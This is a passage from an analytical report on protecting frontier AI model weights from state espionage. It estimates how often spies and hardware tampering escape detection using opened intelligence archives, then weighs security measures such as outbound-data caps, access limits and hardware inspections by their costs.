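| GRU car outside the OPCW, 2018 | No, no confirmed harm | No, the team never got into the network | Yes, as a state action |
| Saudi recruitment at Twitter, 2014–15 | Yes, as misuse, if a contributor learned of it in time | Probably | Yes |
| Xu's approach to the GE engineer, 2017–18 | Probably not, little or no loss | No, no network affected | Doubtful, espionage but hardly a cyber incident |
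| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly, as physical snooping | No, no computer system harmed | Doubtful, no proven state link |

The Lausanne case is the only one that clearly qualifies for inclusion in every dataset, and it does so because the GRU went on to break into a computer network. Someone classifying the incident would probably record it as hacking, which would obscure the role of the two officers in the hotels.

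The table gives an upper limit on which of these cases each dataset contains, because a case can meet the inclusion rules without anyone entering it. Researchers can look up named cases in the EuRepoC and CSIS lists, but not in Verizon's main data, because contributors remove identifying details. The test also covers only the filters after discovery. Somebody discovered every case in the table, so it can't show how many operations go undiscovered.

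### Whether the operations are simply rare

The main rival explanation is that the datasets contain few of these operations because states carry out few of them. Verizon's figures offer some support. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the software flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, and the median time to fix one was 43 days. With so many known flaws unfixed, a state seldom needs to send anyone. Verizon also has contributors that specialise in insider risk, and it still finds little insider misuse.

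Both explanations can be partly right. If top attackers try simpler methods first, as the Defense Science Board thought, these operations could be rare across all the victims in Verizon's data but common against the few that are hard to hack. A well-defended developer could then learn very little about its own risk from an average over all victims.

Random checks would help show whether these operations are rare or just go undetected. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of servers at likely targets, or investigators could review the foreign contacts of a random sample of staff with sensitive access. If they found several implants or spies, that would suggest the operations often go undetected. Repeatedly finding none would suggest they are rare, provided the searchers could recognise a good implant or a careful spy.

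North Korean IT workers who infiltrate companies are a large group of insiders that breach reports alone would have missed. Companies now know to look for them, and Verizon treats their infiltration as a defining feature of 2025. Verizon estimated their number from evidence about the workers themselves rather than from victims' reports. It put the total at about 15,000 possibly stolen identities, with each worker using three to five at a time. That suggests the workers number in the low thousands, though Verizon stresses the uncertainty. But these workers reuse the same tricks at many companies, so they are much easier to find than a source an intelligence service has recruited for one purpose.

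The overlap between independent lists also helps estimate the total number of operations. Suppose that leaks reveal 20 of a country's operations and court cases reveal 15. If ten operations are on both lists, the total is probably small, and the standard estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. If only one operation is on both, the estimate rises to 300. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. But a leak can lead to a prosecution, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

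Many of the cases in the previous three sections surfaced through leaks, tips from allied governments or luck, rather than through companies' routine monitoring. This suggests that routine monitoring misses a lot, but it doesn't show how much. An intelligence service's own files are better evidence of how much it misses, because they can include operations that the victims never noticed.

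## What opened intelligence archives show about undetected operations

Historians can compare a few intelligence services' own records with what the other side discovered, usually because codebreakers read a service's messages, an officer betrayed it, or the state behind it collapsed. The results are rough, and each set of records measures something different.

### Soviet sources in wartime America

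In February 1943 the US Army began a small, secret programme, later codenamed Venona, to read Soviet diplomatic cables (Benson, *The Venona Story*, the official history). The Soviet cipher was unbreakable in theory, but a Soviet procedural error let the codebreakers start reading some messages in 1946. Many turned out to be reports from Soviet intelligence officers about their American sources.

In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (1999) count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who, according to the cables, had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Investigators identified fewer than half of them. Nearly 200 remained known only by cover names, including a Navy captain called "Donald" and an atomic spy called "Quantum".

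Even "fewer than half" overstates how many the United States detected at the time, because investigators got many of the names from the decrypted cables, which nobody could read until the war was over. Soviet intelligence recruited Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, in 1944. Investigators identified her in December 1948 and arrested her in March 1949. *The Power of Counterintelligence* (ClearanceJobs, 2022) describes this as the first arrest from a Venona lead.

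Before the decrypts, the best information came from defectors. Elizabeth Bentley, who had worked for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945 and accused several dozen mid-level officials. If she accused about 50 people, and all of them were among the 349, she named about 14% of the total. The real overlap is uncertain, and other defectors supplied more names. But the White House met the FBI's reports with "indifference and skepticism" until early 1947, so identifying someone didn't necessarily lead to action.

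Very few cases reached a court. Haynes and Klehr list six people who were identified in the cables and prosecuted, less than 2% of the 349. The list is incomplete, but even 20 prosecutions would be under 6%. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed atomic secrets to the Soviets and did not confess when the FBI questioned him. The only direct evidence against him was in the decrypts, which the government would not reveal in court, so he was never charged.

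The total of 349 could be too low or too high. The codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, so there were probably more sources. But a covert tie could involve much less than stealing secrets, and one person may have had two cover names.

The US government kept the cables secret until 1995. By the 1980s, Haynes and Klehr write, many commentators and perhaps most academic historians had concluded that Soviet espionage in the United States had been minor. The public record was incomplete, and many of them took the lack of evidence in it as a sign that little had happened.

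### East Germany's agents in the West

In the first half of 1990, the HVA, the foreign intelligence arm of East Germany's ministry of state security (the Stasi), destroyed almost all of its archive. But the CIA had obtained microfilms of the HVA's card indexes, now known as the Rosenholz files, and in 1998 an archivist decoded a database of the information HVA agents had delivered.

The cards alone do not show who was an agent, so researchers have to combine them with other records. According to Baltic Worlds, the main index has 293,000 cards because it covers anyone who interested the HVA, and several people often shared one registration number. Names beginning with La, Le and Li are missing.

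Müller-Enbergs (2021), in *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage*, counts 1,553 West German agents working for the HVA in 1988. Other parts of the Stasi also had agents there, and Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, puts the total at about 3,000 in the late 1980s and about 12,000 over forty years.

An agent who was still working in 1988 had almost certainly escaped arrest, so the list can't directly show what share the West Germans caught. The recruitment dates are more useful. About 80 of the agents had started in the 1950s, 220 in the 1960s, 450 in the 1970s and 800 in the 1980s, so 48% had been working since before 1980. If the HVA recruited at a steady rate, that share implies that about 8% of its agents left each year. At that rate, about 20% would date from before 1970, and the actual figure is 19%.

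That 8% covers every reason for leaving, including death, retirement, a change of job and loss of nerve, so the chance of being caught in a given year must have been lower. A second calculation gives a similar rate. Müller-Enbergs estimates that the HVA had about 6,000 West German agents over the whole period. If it usually had about 1,500 at a time, the average agent served for about ten years, and about 10% left each year.

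So 10% a year is a reasonable upper limit on the rate at which established agents were caught. It may be too low for new agents, because a list of agents still working in 1988 leaves out anyone the West Germans caught within months of starting.

West Germany caught many spies. TIME's *Espionage the Biggest Net*, from the early 1960s, reported more than 18,000 arrests of Communist spies there in nine years. A report in the CIA's *Clemens, Hans Max, Vol. 3* gives 4,645 espionage cases for 1962 and 4,025 for 1963. These numbers are high compared with 12,000 Stasi agents in forty years because they cover all the Communist services and include many minor cases.

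An incident dataset for West Germany in 1963 would therefore have contained thousands of spies, but it would have missed about 80 people whom the HVA had recruited in the 1950s and who were still working for it in 1988. A defender can catch many spies and still miss some who stay in place for decades.

Some agents came close to discovery. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland, einig Spitzel-Land?* (2011), an account of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, describes a productive source with the code name "Fichtel". West German investigators questioned him in the early 1980s because an HVA courier had stayed in his flat. He persuaded them that the visitor was an ordinary tourist looking for a room. A court convicted him only after reunification.

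Maddrell writes in *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89* that the HVA also had agents in West German counterintelligence, who warned it of any developing risk to its other spies. These warnings were part of the reason the detection rate was low.

Opening the files led to few convictions. By April 1998 prosecutors had investigated all 1,553 agents, dropped 1,134 cases for lack of suspicion or evidence, and convicted 181 people. A dataset built from convictions would contain about 12% of the agents, even though investigators had the HVA's own index. The destroyed files and West Germany's time limits on prosecution explain much of the low conviction rate, and some of those investigated may have been innocent.

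The records also count against exaggerated claims. The historian Hubertus Knabe argued that the Stasi had infiltrated West Germany so thoroughly that the country's history needed rewriting. Müller-Enbergs considers this scientifically unsound and says the Stasi was numerically far from infiltrating the country. Before the files opened, an assumption of 50,000 undetected agents would have been as hard to refute as an assumption of 500.

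### What the industrial spies delivered

Science and technology was the HVA's largest field in West Germany, accounting for 39% of its sources inside target organisations. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured what East Germany gained from this kind of spying.

They used the database that survived the HVA's dissolution. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. HVA staff had given each piece a date, a source and keywords, so the economists could assign most of them to one or more of 16 industries. They tested whether East Germany caught up faster in industries about which it had recently received more information. They measured this by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of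 labour and capital don't explain, and accounted for each side's patents and how far behind the industry had started.

The HVA may have targeted industries that were going to improve anyway, so the economists repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start, and again using the sudden loss of certain informants. Both versions gave a somewhat larger effect. The economists also found no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, where the spying should have made no difference.

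According to the published study, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. In the 2017 version, the economists put the average productivity gap at 189% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, an effect they called modest. In electronics, the gap would have been 562% instead of 416%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method, but the economists found a real gain in both versions.

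A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and half the informants delivered no more than four items each. Many undetected agents therefore did little harm. That isn't very reassuring for a frontier developer, because one delivery could contain everything a thief needs.

Even this database doesn't show who was caught. Informants stopped reporting throughout the period, and Glitz and Meyersson could not establish why.

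### Farewell and Crypto AG

In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, gave France about 4,000 documents on how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. The documents included the names of more than 200 KGB officers who did this work abroad and leads to more than 100 of their sources. No public account gives the number of these people Western services already knew about, so the documents don't provide a detection rate.

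The opened archives show how a case can be attributed to the wrong beneficiary. In 1980 the KGB's technology directorate got just over half of its material from allied services, mainly those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. West German investigators who caught an engineer working for East Germany's HVA would reasonably have recorded an East German operation, although the engineer's documents may have been most useful to the Soviet Union.

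The Crypto AG case is the closest thing to an opened archive on altered equipment. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company in 1970 and sold many customers cipher machines whose messages they could read. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Journalists revealed the operation in February 2020 after obtaining internal CIA and German histories of it. Over the decades, more than 120 governments bought the company's machines.

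A few customers became suspicious. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982, but a company representative allayed its concerns. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. If those were the only two, fewer than 2% of customers became suspicious. But a government that quietly changed supplier would leave no public trace, so the true share could be several times higher.

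In the 1990s, newspapers printed detailed and fairly accurate allegations about the company, but many governments kept buying from it. Proof became public about 25 years later.

Crypto AG is a single operation with many victims, so it can't show how often operations of this kind are discovered. It also involved selling rigged equipment instead of intercepting someone else's, and customers had years to examine the machines.

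### The 231 US operations of 2011

The *Washington Post* reported 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, citing a secret US intelligence budget that Snowden leaked. The figure allows a rough check on how well incident datasets cover remote intrusion, the category they are supposed to cover best.

Hardly any of the 231 operations were public at the time. Researchers discovered Duqu, spyware related to Stuxnet, in 2011 and a larger program called Flame in 2012. Both are widely thought to come from the United States, Israel or both. Even if outsiders knew of ten US operations from 2011 by the time the budget leaked in 2013, that would be only about 4% of the 231.

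The estimate is weak because nobody outside the government knows what counted as one operation. Dozens of operations may have used the same software, in which case researchers who found it had partly uncovered all of them. Victims may also have found intrusions and not disclosed them.

Even so, 4% is far below the 19% of remote intrusions that reach the dataset in the previous section's worked example. The example's rates may be about right for states in general but much too high for the most capable ones. If so, the datasets also miss most of what leading states do over networks, and the bias against physical operations may be smaller for those states than the example suggests.

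### How far the estimates carry

| Records | What the total counts | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Venona | 349 people with covert ties to Soviet intelligence | Perhaps 14% from Bentley's testimony; under half with the decrypts; a few per cent prosecuted |
| HVA files | 1,553 West German agents active in 1988 | At most about 10% a year for established agents |
| Farewell | Soviet technology collectors and their sources | Unknown |
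| Crypto AG | More than 120 customer governments | Two known to have been suspicious, under 2% |
| Leaked US budget | 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 | Perhaps 4% public within two years |

The Venona figures suggest that human sources have very roughly a 14% to 50% chance of discovery, depending on whether one counts what a defector revealed or what investigators knew after years of codebreaking. The 20% chance in the worked example is near the bottom of that range. The HVA figure is a yearly rate, so it can't be added to the range directly.

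If an agent's chance of being caught was at most 10% a year, one who worked for only six months would have had at most about a 5% chance of being caught. That figure may understate the risk of stealing model weights, because copying terabytes at once is far more conspicuous than passing on a few documents at a time, as HVA agents typically did.

Some conditions have also changed in the defender's favour. Many HVA sources could photograph a paper file without leaving a record, whereas a modern company can log every file an employee opens. This should raise detection rates, but only if somebody reads the logs. Twitter and Google both had records of their employees' activity and took months to act on them.

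Recruiting was probably also easier. Most of the Soviet Union's American spies were Communists, and the American Communist Party helped find them. Müller-Enbergs reports that between 54% and 68% of the HVA's West German agents joined out of political conviction, and fewer than 1% under pressure. East German officers also shared a language, and often relatives, with the people they approached. No foreign service has a comparable pool of sympathisers at AI companies, so a service recruiting there would probably have to approach more people who refuse, and some of them would report the approach.

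Other differences favour the attacker. West Germany and the United States had national counterintelligence services with legal powers to follow suspects and read their mail. Companies have no such services or powers, and many have only recently begun to hire counterintelligence specialists.

The archives are also an unusual sample, because they have opened mainly for services exposed by the collapse of a state, a broken cipher or a traitor. The HVA was one of the most successful services of its time, and it lost its files because East Germany fell, not because its agents made mistakes. Its detection rate may be unusually low, so one can't assume that services with closed archives were more careful and had even lower rates. Crypto AG and the leaked US budget are partial exceptions because they concern services that are still working, but outsiders saw only selected documents in both cases.

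Some of these biases raise the estimates and others lower them, and nobody can say which is largest. The estimates are good evidence that capable services have often kept most of their human sources hidden for years, but they are too rough for a developer to judge whether the figure today is 10% or 40%.

### Why there is no similar count for altered equipment

Almost all the usable totals are for human spies, because intelligence services need to keep track of their agents. The HVA gave each agent a code name and a registration number, and its staff graded what the agent delivered. Copies of these details ended up in several places, so some survived when the HVA destroyed its main archive. Agents can also confess, stand trial or write memoirs, and an officer who defects can name them.

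Altering a router creates far fewer records of this kind. A small technical unit may keep the only list, and the device usually ends up as scrap. Within the Stasi, other departments supplied the HVA with bugging equipment and intercepted radio traffic, so even a complete register of HVA agents wouldn't include the bugging and interception operations. Close-access operations also leave few records, because a team that parks outside a building for an afternoon doesn't need a file that lasts twenty years.

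The countries that did the most of this work have kept their records closed. American inspectors found sixteen bugged typewriters, but only Soviet intelligence files could show how many other machines the Soviets altered, and Haynes and Klehr did not expect those archives to open soon. The NSA documents that Snowden leaked describe interdictions of equipment bound for Syria and for one other target. They don't include a list of shipments, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many other interdictions there were.

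## How to weigh attacks that are seldom observed

To set a security budget, a developer needs to estimate how often someone will attempt a given attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a theft would cost. It may have to estimate the frequency of attempts without any recorded cases.

### What an empty record rules out

Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a feared side effect. They use the "rule of three": if none of *n* patients had the side effect, the 95% upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. For a trial of 300 patients, that limit is about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to this kind of research, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long before drawing conclusions from a zero.

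Suppose ten frontier developers have each gone five years without a confirmed case of a state altering their hardware. That makes 50 company-years. If investigators would have discovered every such operation, the upper limit is 3/50, or 0.06 operations per company per year, which is about one every 17 years. If they would have discovered only one in ten, the limit is 0.6, or more than one every two years. The general formula is:

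upper limit on the yearly rate = 3 ÷ (company-years × detection probability)

The 3 comes from the probability that no case is recorded. If operations happen at random at a yearly rate *r* per company, and each is detected with probability *d*, that probability is e^(−*rNd*) over *N* company-years. It falls to 5% when *rNd* is about 3.

These are limits, not estimates, and the true rate could be zero. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. A developer content with 80% confidence would replace the 3 with 1.6, which would lower the limits to about 0.03 and 0.3.

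*Missing data as data* uses burglary to show why a lack of reports can be weak evidence that something is rare. If 99% of a city's residents reply to a survey and all say they had no burglaries, burglary there is rare if it happens at all, but if only 10% reply, it could still be common. The public record on altered hardware is probably much more like the survey with 10% of replies.

The calculation also weights every company-year equally. If only ten of the 50 resemble the coming year, because models have only recently become valuable enough for states to target, the limits rise fivefold, to 0.3 and 3. The most recent years also provide the weakest evidence, because attacks take time to discover, as with the Soviet typewriter bugs, which went undetected for almost eight years.

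### How far silence should change a planner's mind

A planner may want to know whether an operation has already happened. If 200 of 1,000 companies have been targets, and none knows whether it was one of them, each has a 20% chance of having been a target.

If 200 of 1,000 companies are targets and the detection probability is 90%, 180 targets find out. The 820 companies that have heard nothing include the other 20, so each has a 2.4% chance of being a target. If the detection probability is 10%, only 20 targets find out. The 980 companies that have heard nothing then include 180 targets, so each has an 18% chance of being one, close to the 20% for all companies.

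The table shows the same calculation for planners who start from different beliefs. Each figure is the chance of an operation after hearing nothing.

| Detection probability | Planner who began at 2% | Planner who began at 20% | Planner who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 47% |

This explains much of the dispute about seldom-observed attacks. All three planners keep roughly the estimates they started with when detection is poor. When detection is good and no attacks are observed, even the most worried planner's estimate falls below 10%.

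The Venona cables suggest that the probability of detecting a human source is very roughly 14% to 50%. At those rates, detecting none would lower a 20% starting belief that one is present to between 11% and 18%. There is no such range for altered hardware.

### Comparing a rare attack with a common one

The expected yearly loss from an attack is the chance that someone attempts it in a given year, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the cost of a success. Suppose a state tries to plant a device in 1% of years and succeeds half the time, while hackers try to break in during 50% of years and succeed once in a hundred attempts. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance per year of ending in theft. If losing the weights would cost the developer, say, $10 billion, each attack has an expected loss of $50 million a year.

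Even an incident dataset that recorded every attempt over ten years would have a 90% chance of containing no planted device, though it would probably contain about five of the hacking attempts.

Even when two threats have equal expected losses, a developer should spend its next sum of money where it would reduce those losses most. Suppose its network is already well defended, and another $2 million a year would cut hackers' success rate from 1% to 0.9%. That reduces expected losses by $5 million. If the developer has done nothing about planted devices, the same $2 million might cut their success rate from 50% to 25%, which reduces expected losses by $25 million. But if its network were so weak that hackers succeeded 20% of the time, and $2 million would halve that rate, the reduction would be $500 million. In this example, the developer should therefore fix basic network security first, then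 spend on stopping planted devices.

### Known and guessed inputs

A developer can find out what a security measure costs by asking for quotes. It also knows roughly how many company-years have passed without a public case, although other companies may be keeping cases quiet. The other inputs are guesses of varying quality. RAND's expert scores give estimates of the chance of success, but they assume an average technology company. There is almost no evidence on the number of attempts.

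The harm a theft would cause is also uncertain. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could cause. A company that invests heavily in security on its own may also fall behind its competitors. So even a company with perfect estimates of the probabilities would probably spend less on security than the public would want.

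When the inputs are guesses, one way to judge a security measure is to calculate how often an attack must be attempted for the measure to be worth its cost. If an attack succeeds half the time and causes a $10 billion loss when it does, a measure that halves its success rate saves an average of $2.5 billion per attempt. At a cost of $1 million a year, the measure pays for itself if the attack is attempted more than once in 2,500 years. At $100 million a year, it pays for itself only if attempts occur more than once in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year.

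A planner may find it easier to judge whether the annual attack rate is above or below 4% than to estimate the rate itself. The record can't show which side of 4% it falls on, because 50 company-years without an observed attack are consistent with a rate of 6%, even if every attack is detected. The $1 million measure is much easier to decide on, because few people would be confident that the true rate is below one attack in 2,500 years.

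### When attackers change route

So far the calculation has treated each attack separately, but a state that wants the weights can choose how to get them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. By that logic, closing a cheap route should make some attackers give up and others switch to a more expensive one.

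Suppose a state tries to steal the weights by hacking in 10% of years and succeeds 20% of the time, so the chance of a theft is 2% a year. The developer then improves its network until hacking succeeds only 2% of the time, and expects the risk to fall to 0.2%. If the state now makes half of its attempts through a recruited employee instead, with a 20% chance of success, the risk falls only to 1.1%, which is a 45% reduction instead of the 90% the developer expected.

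The GRU's habit of sending officers in person when remote hacking failed suggests that some states do switch methods, though how often they would do so against an AI company is a guess. If attackers switch at all, measures that work against several kinds of attack become more valuable, because an attacker can't avoid them by changing methods.

### Measures ranked by how much they cover

The table orders seven measures by how many of the four kinds of attack they hinder: remote intrusion, hardware interdiction, close-access operations and human sources.

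| Measure | What it hinders | Where it enters RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving the weight store | All four | SL3 as one option, SL4 in hardware |
| Few people and devices with access | Remote intrusion, close access, human sources | SL2 for devices, SL3 for people |
| Two-person approval | Remote intrusion, close access, human sources | SL3 |
| Random hardware inspection | Interdiction, and tampering by visitors or staff | Weekly inspection of all isolated devices at SL5 |
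| Sweeps for planted devices | Close access, human sources | SL3 |
| Staff vetting and support | Human sources | SL3, stricter at SL4 and SL5 |
| Tamper-evident delivery | Interdiction | No entry |

The count is crude because it ignores how well each measure works. But the measures at the top also stop hackers, so they would be worth buying even for a planner who thinks physical operations hardly ever happen. Most of the measures on the list first appear at SL3, roughly the next step for today's developers. In a talk titled *Security*, the lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

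**Limits on outgoing data.** *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, recommends hardware that physically caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues value the cap because it works even if nobody notices the theft, so a developer that installs one depends much less on the probability of detecting a theft, which is the input it knows least about.

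In RAND's example for SL3, a developer might let researchers run any code on the weights, provided that no more than 400 kilobytes an hour come out. Two terabytes of weights would take about 570 years to steal at that rate, or about 140 years if compressed to a quarter of that size. In its SL4 example, hardware limits total output across all network connections to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, so stealing a quarter-size copy would take five years. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be a tenth of the full size or less, which would cut the time to two years or less.

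The SL5 limit covers every way out, including drives and paper, but it is surprisingly generous at 50 gigabytes a month. A thief could remove a quarter-size copy of a two-terabyte model in ten months without exceeding it. The accompanying rules matter more for a model of this size. Several people must approve each removal, and no storage device may hold more than a hundredth of the full weights, so the thief would need 25 approved devices to take that copy.

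RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups may be right about different uses of a model. A research team may manage with a small allowance, but a service that sends a billion two-kilobyte replies a day sends out two terabytes. For public services, RAND suggested in 2024 a tamper-proof device that can run a model but can't output its weights, though it knew of no existing example. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design with strict partitions and one-way data links.

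A cap on network transfers also creates a new target. Thiergart and colleagues want larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which somebody has to carry between buildings.

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of its experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

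If each person with access had a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a human source, a group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one new source each year, and a group of 50 would have a 5% chance. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 would reduce the risk by less than this, because an intelligence service would concentrate on the 50, but 50 people are also much easier to look after.

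Two-person approval works best when a source can't choose who the second person will be, so developers should rotate the pairs. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights. This gives other colleagues time to notice a change that two people have approved.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and examine critical components with x-rays and electrical tests. They also propose that every link between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. If an intelligence service had an independent 10% chance of compromising each device, it would have a 1% chance of compromising both.

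Tamper-evident packaging can reveal a clumsy opening, but an intelligence service that has practised on the same packaging may be able to reproduce the packaging. This measure is last on the list because it covers only interdiction and offers no protection once the equipment is in use. It may still be good value, since seals cost little compared with an x-ray laboratory.

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes sweeping for unauthorised devices roughly every month and rescreening staff with access every six months. Thiergart and colleagues rescreen their most trusted staff only every 13 months, and say that vetting by a private company is inherently limited. Colleagues may notice more than a background check reveals. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information out, people had seen worrying behaviour before the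 arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy and to help staff who are in trouble.

Published prices are scarce, and RAND gives none for these measures. It says an SL3 security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. That would be 250 people at a company of 5,000. If they earned the $200,000 to $500,000 that most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay, their salaries would total $50 million to $125 million a year. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

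### What deliberate searching adds

Inspections and sweeps can catch an attacker, and they also make finding nothing more informative. With a detection probability of 10%, finding nothing lowered the earlier planner's belief from 20% to 18%. If the company adds inspections that would find 60% of the operations it would otherwise miss, the detection probability rises to 64%, and finding nothing lowers the planner's belief from 20% to 8%.

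Where inspectors look matters a lot. Suppose a developer inspects 300 of its 10,000 servers at random and finds nothing. By the rule of three, no more than about 1% of the servers are altered, but that could still be 100 machines. If an intelligence service altered only three, the inspectors had about a 9% chance of picking at least one of them.

The developer would do better to concentrate on the machines an attacker most wants. If 50 servers hold encryption keys or control outgoing traffic, inspecting 25 of them at random gives a 50% chance of examining any given altered one. The developer should still inspect some of its other servers, because otherwise an attacker who learns the policy will choose one of those. All these figures hold only if the inspectors would recognise an implant when they saw it.

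A developer can partly test that assumption by hiding dummy devices and counting how many its own staff find. If they find 12 out of 20, the detection probability for devices of that kind is about 60%, plus or minus roughly 20 points. RAND's benchmarks include several similar exercises. At SL3, the company tests its defences against physical intrusion and stages attacks to see whether employees report them. At SL4, it places software beside the weights that continually tries to get out. A real intelligence service will hide things better than the company's testers do, so the results are upper limits, but they are still much better than a guess.

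Searches that find nothing provide reassurance slowly. With a detection probability of 64%, it would take about 117 company-years of clean results to bring the upper limit on the yearly rate down to 4%, the level at which the $100 million programme breaks even. Ten developers that pooled their results would need almost 12 years. But a confirmed implant would change every developer's budget within weeks if the company that found it told the others. Random inspection may also deter an intelligence service, because losing one implant can expose others of the same design.

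### Objections and replies

Many people in the industry worry more about security slowing research than about its price. Miles Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think AI systems can't be protected from states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he accepts that theft is hard to prevent, but argues that preventing it is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good thing to protect.

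Security measures could easily cost more in slowed research than in equipment. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research, a measure that wastes 1% of that effort costs $100 million. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights and require staff to test and sign every program first. They accept that training a model across several sites might become infeasible. Safety research would suffer too. RAND notes that popular tools for studying what goes on inside a model don't meet its SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights.

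Building better tools before imposing the rules is part of the answer. Thiergart and colleagues leave a larger network, outside the most protected area, for experiments that don't need the weights. Nevo recommends developing the means to reach SL5 without necessarily using them all yet, and the task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparing in advance this way postpones most of the slowdown until developers switch.

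The cost objection is strongest at SL5. Suppose a secure facility costs $30 billion and lasts 15 years, which works out to $2 billion a year. If a successful theft caused a $10 billion loss, and success rates were the same as before, the facility would be worth its cost only if someone attempted a theft in at least 80% of years. If the loss to the whole country were $1 trillion, an attempt rate of 0.8% would be enough. This is a good argument for governments to pay for such facilities, as Nevo proposes. The calculation also somewhat overstates the cost of security, since much of the $30 billion would buy computing capacity that the developer needs anyway.

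Staff have their own reasons to object. Under the draft SL5 standard, employees in the middle tier would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the next tier would give notice of travel, and the most trusted would accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The standard builds on US government guidance that suggests using personnel records to spot patterns such as conflict with colleagues. The guidance says this could raise significant privacy concerns.

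A developer can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. If a cap on outgoing data and two-person approval make it hard for any one employee to steal the weights, the developer has less need to know about employees' private lives. It can then reserve the most intrusive checks for the few dozen people who could still do serious damage, and pay them for the inconvenience.

Critics can also fairly say that the calculations here present guesses as numbers. The same problem arises in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. A security manager could similarly overstate the frequency of unobserved attacks by presenting the 0.6 operations a year as a forecast.

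But a planner who refuses to write down a number is still guessing. A company that spends nothing on inspecting hardware has in effect assumed that the attempt rate is very low, and nobody can challenge that assumption because it is unstated. The same drug safety article notes that official guidance tells specialists not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. A planner who takes the risk of interdiction directly from breach statistics is doing the equivalent. Planners should be open about the uncertainty by using ranges, and should distrust any decision that changes when a guess moves slightly.

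### Where the two views still spend differently

Planners who work from recorded attacks and those who start from what states can do should be able to agree on many defences. Limits on outgoing data, restricted access and two-person approval help against hackers and lone employees, whose attacks are well documented. Both groups should also pay for some sweeps and a small inspection programme, because these are cheap compared with the possible loss and would produce evidence that neither group has.

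The two planners would disagree about expensive measures that help only against states. Suppose the first puts the chance of an attempted interdiction at 0.1% a year, and the second at 5%. If a measure saves $2.5 billion per attempt, the first will pay up to $2.5 million a year for it, and the second up to $125 million. An x-ray laboratory with specialist staff might well cost more than the first would pay but less than the second would.

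Shielding is a harder case. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks that hold the weights to cut escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Shielding does little against other ways of stealing weights, and even RAND's experts gave leading states only modest chances of success with this kind of eavesdropping. A planner who relies on the record of observed attacks would leave it out, while one who starts from attackers' capabilities might include it in a new building, where it is much easier to install, and leave existing buildings alone.
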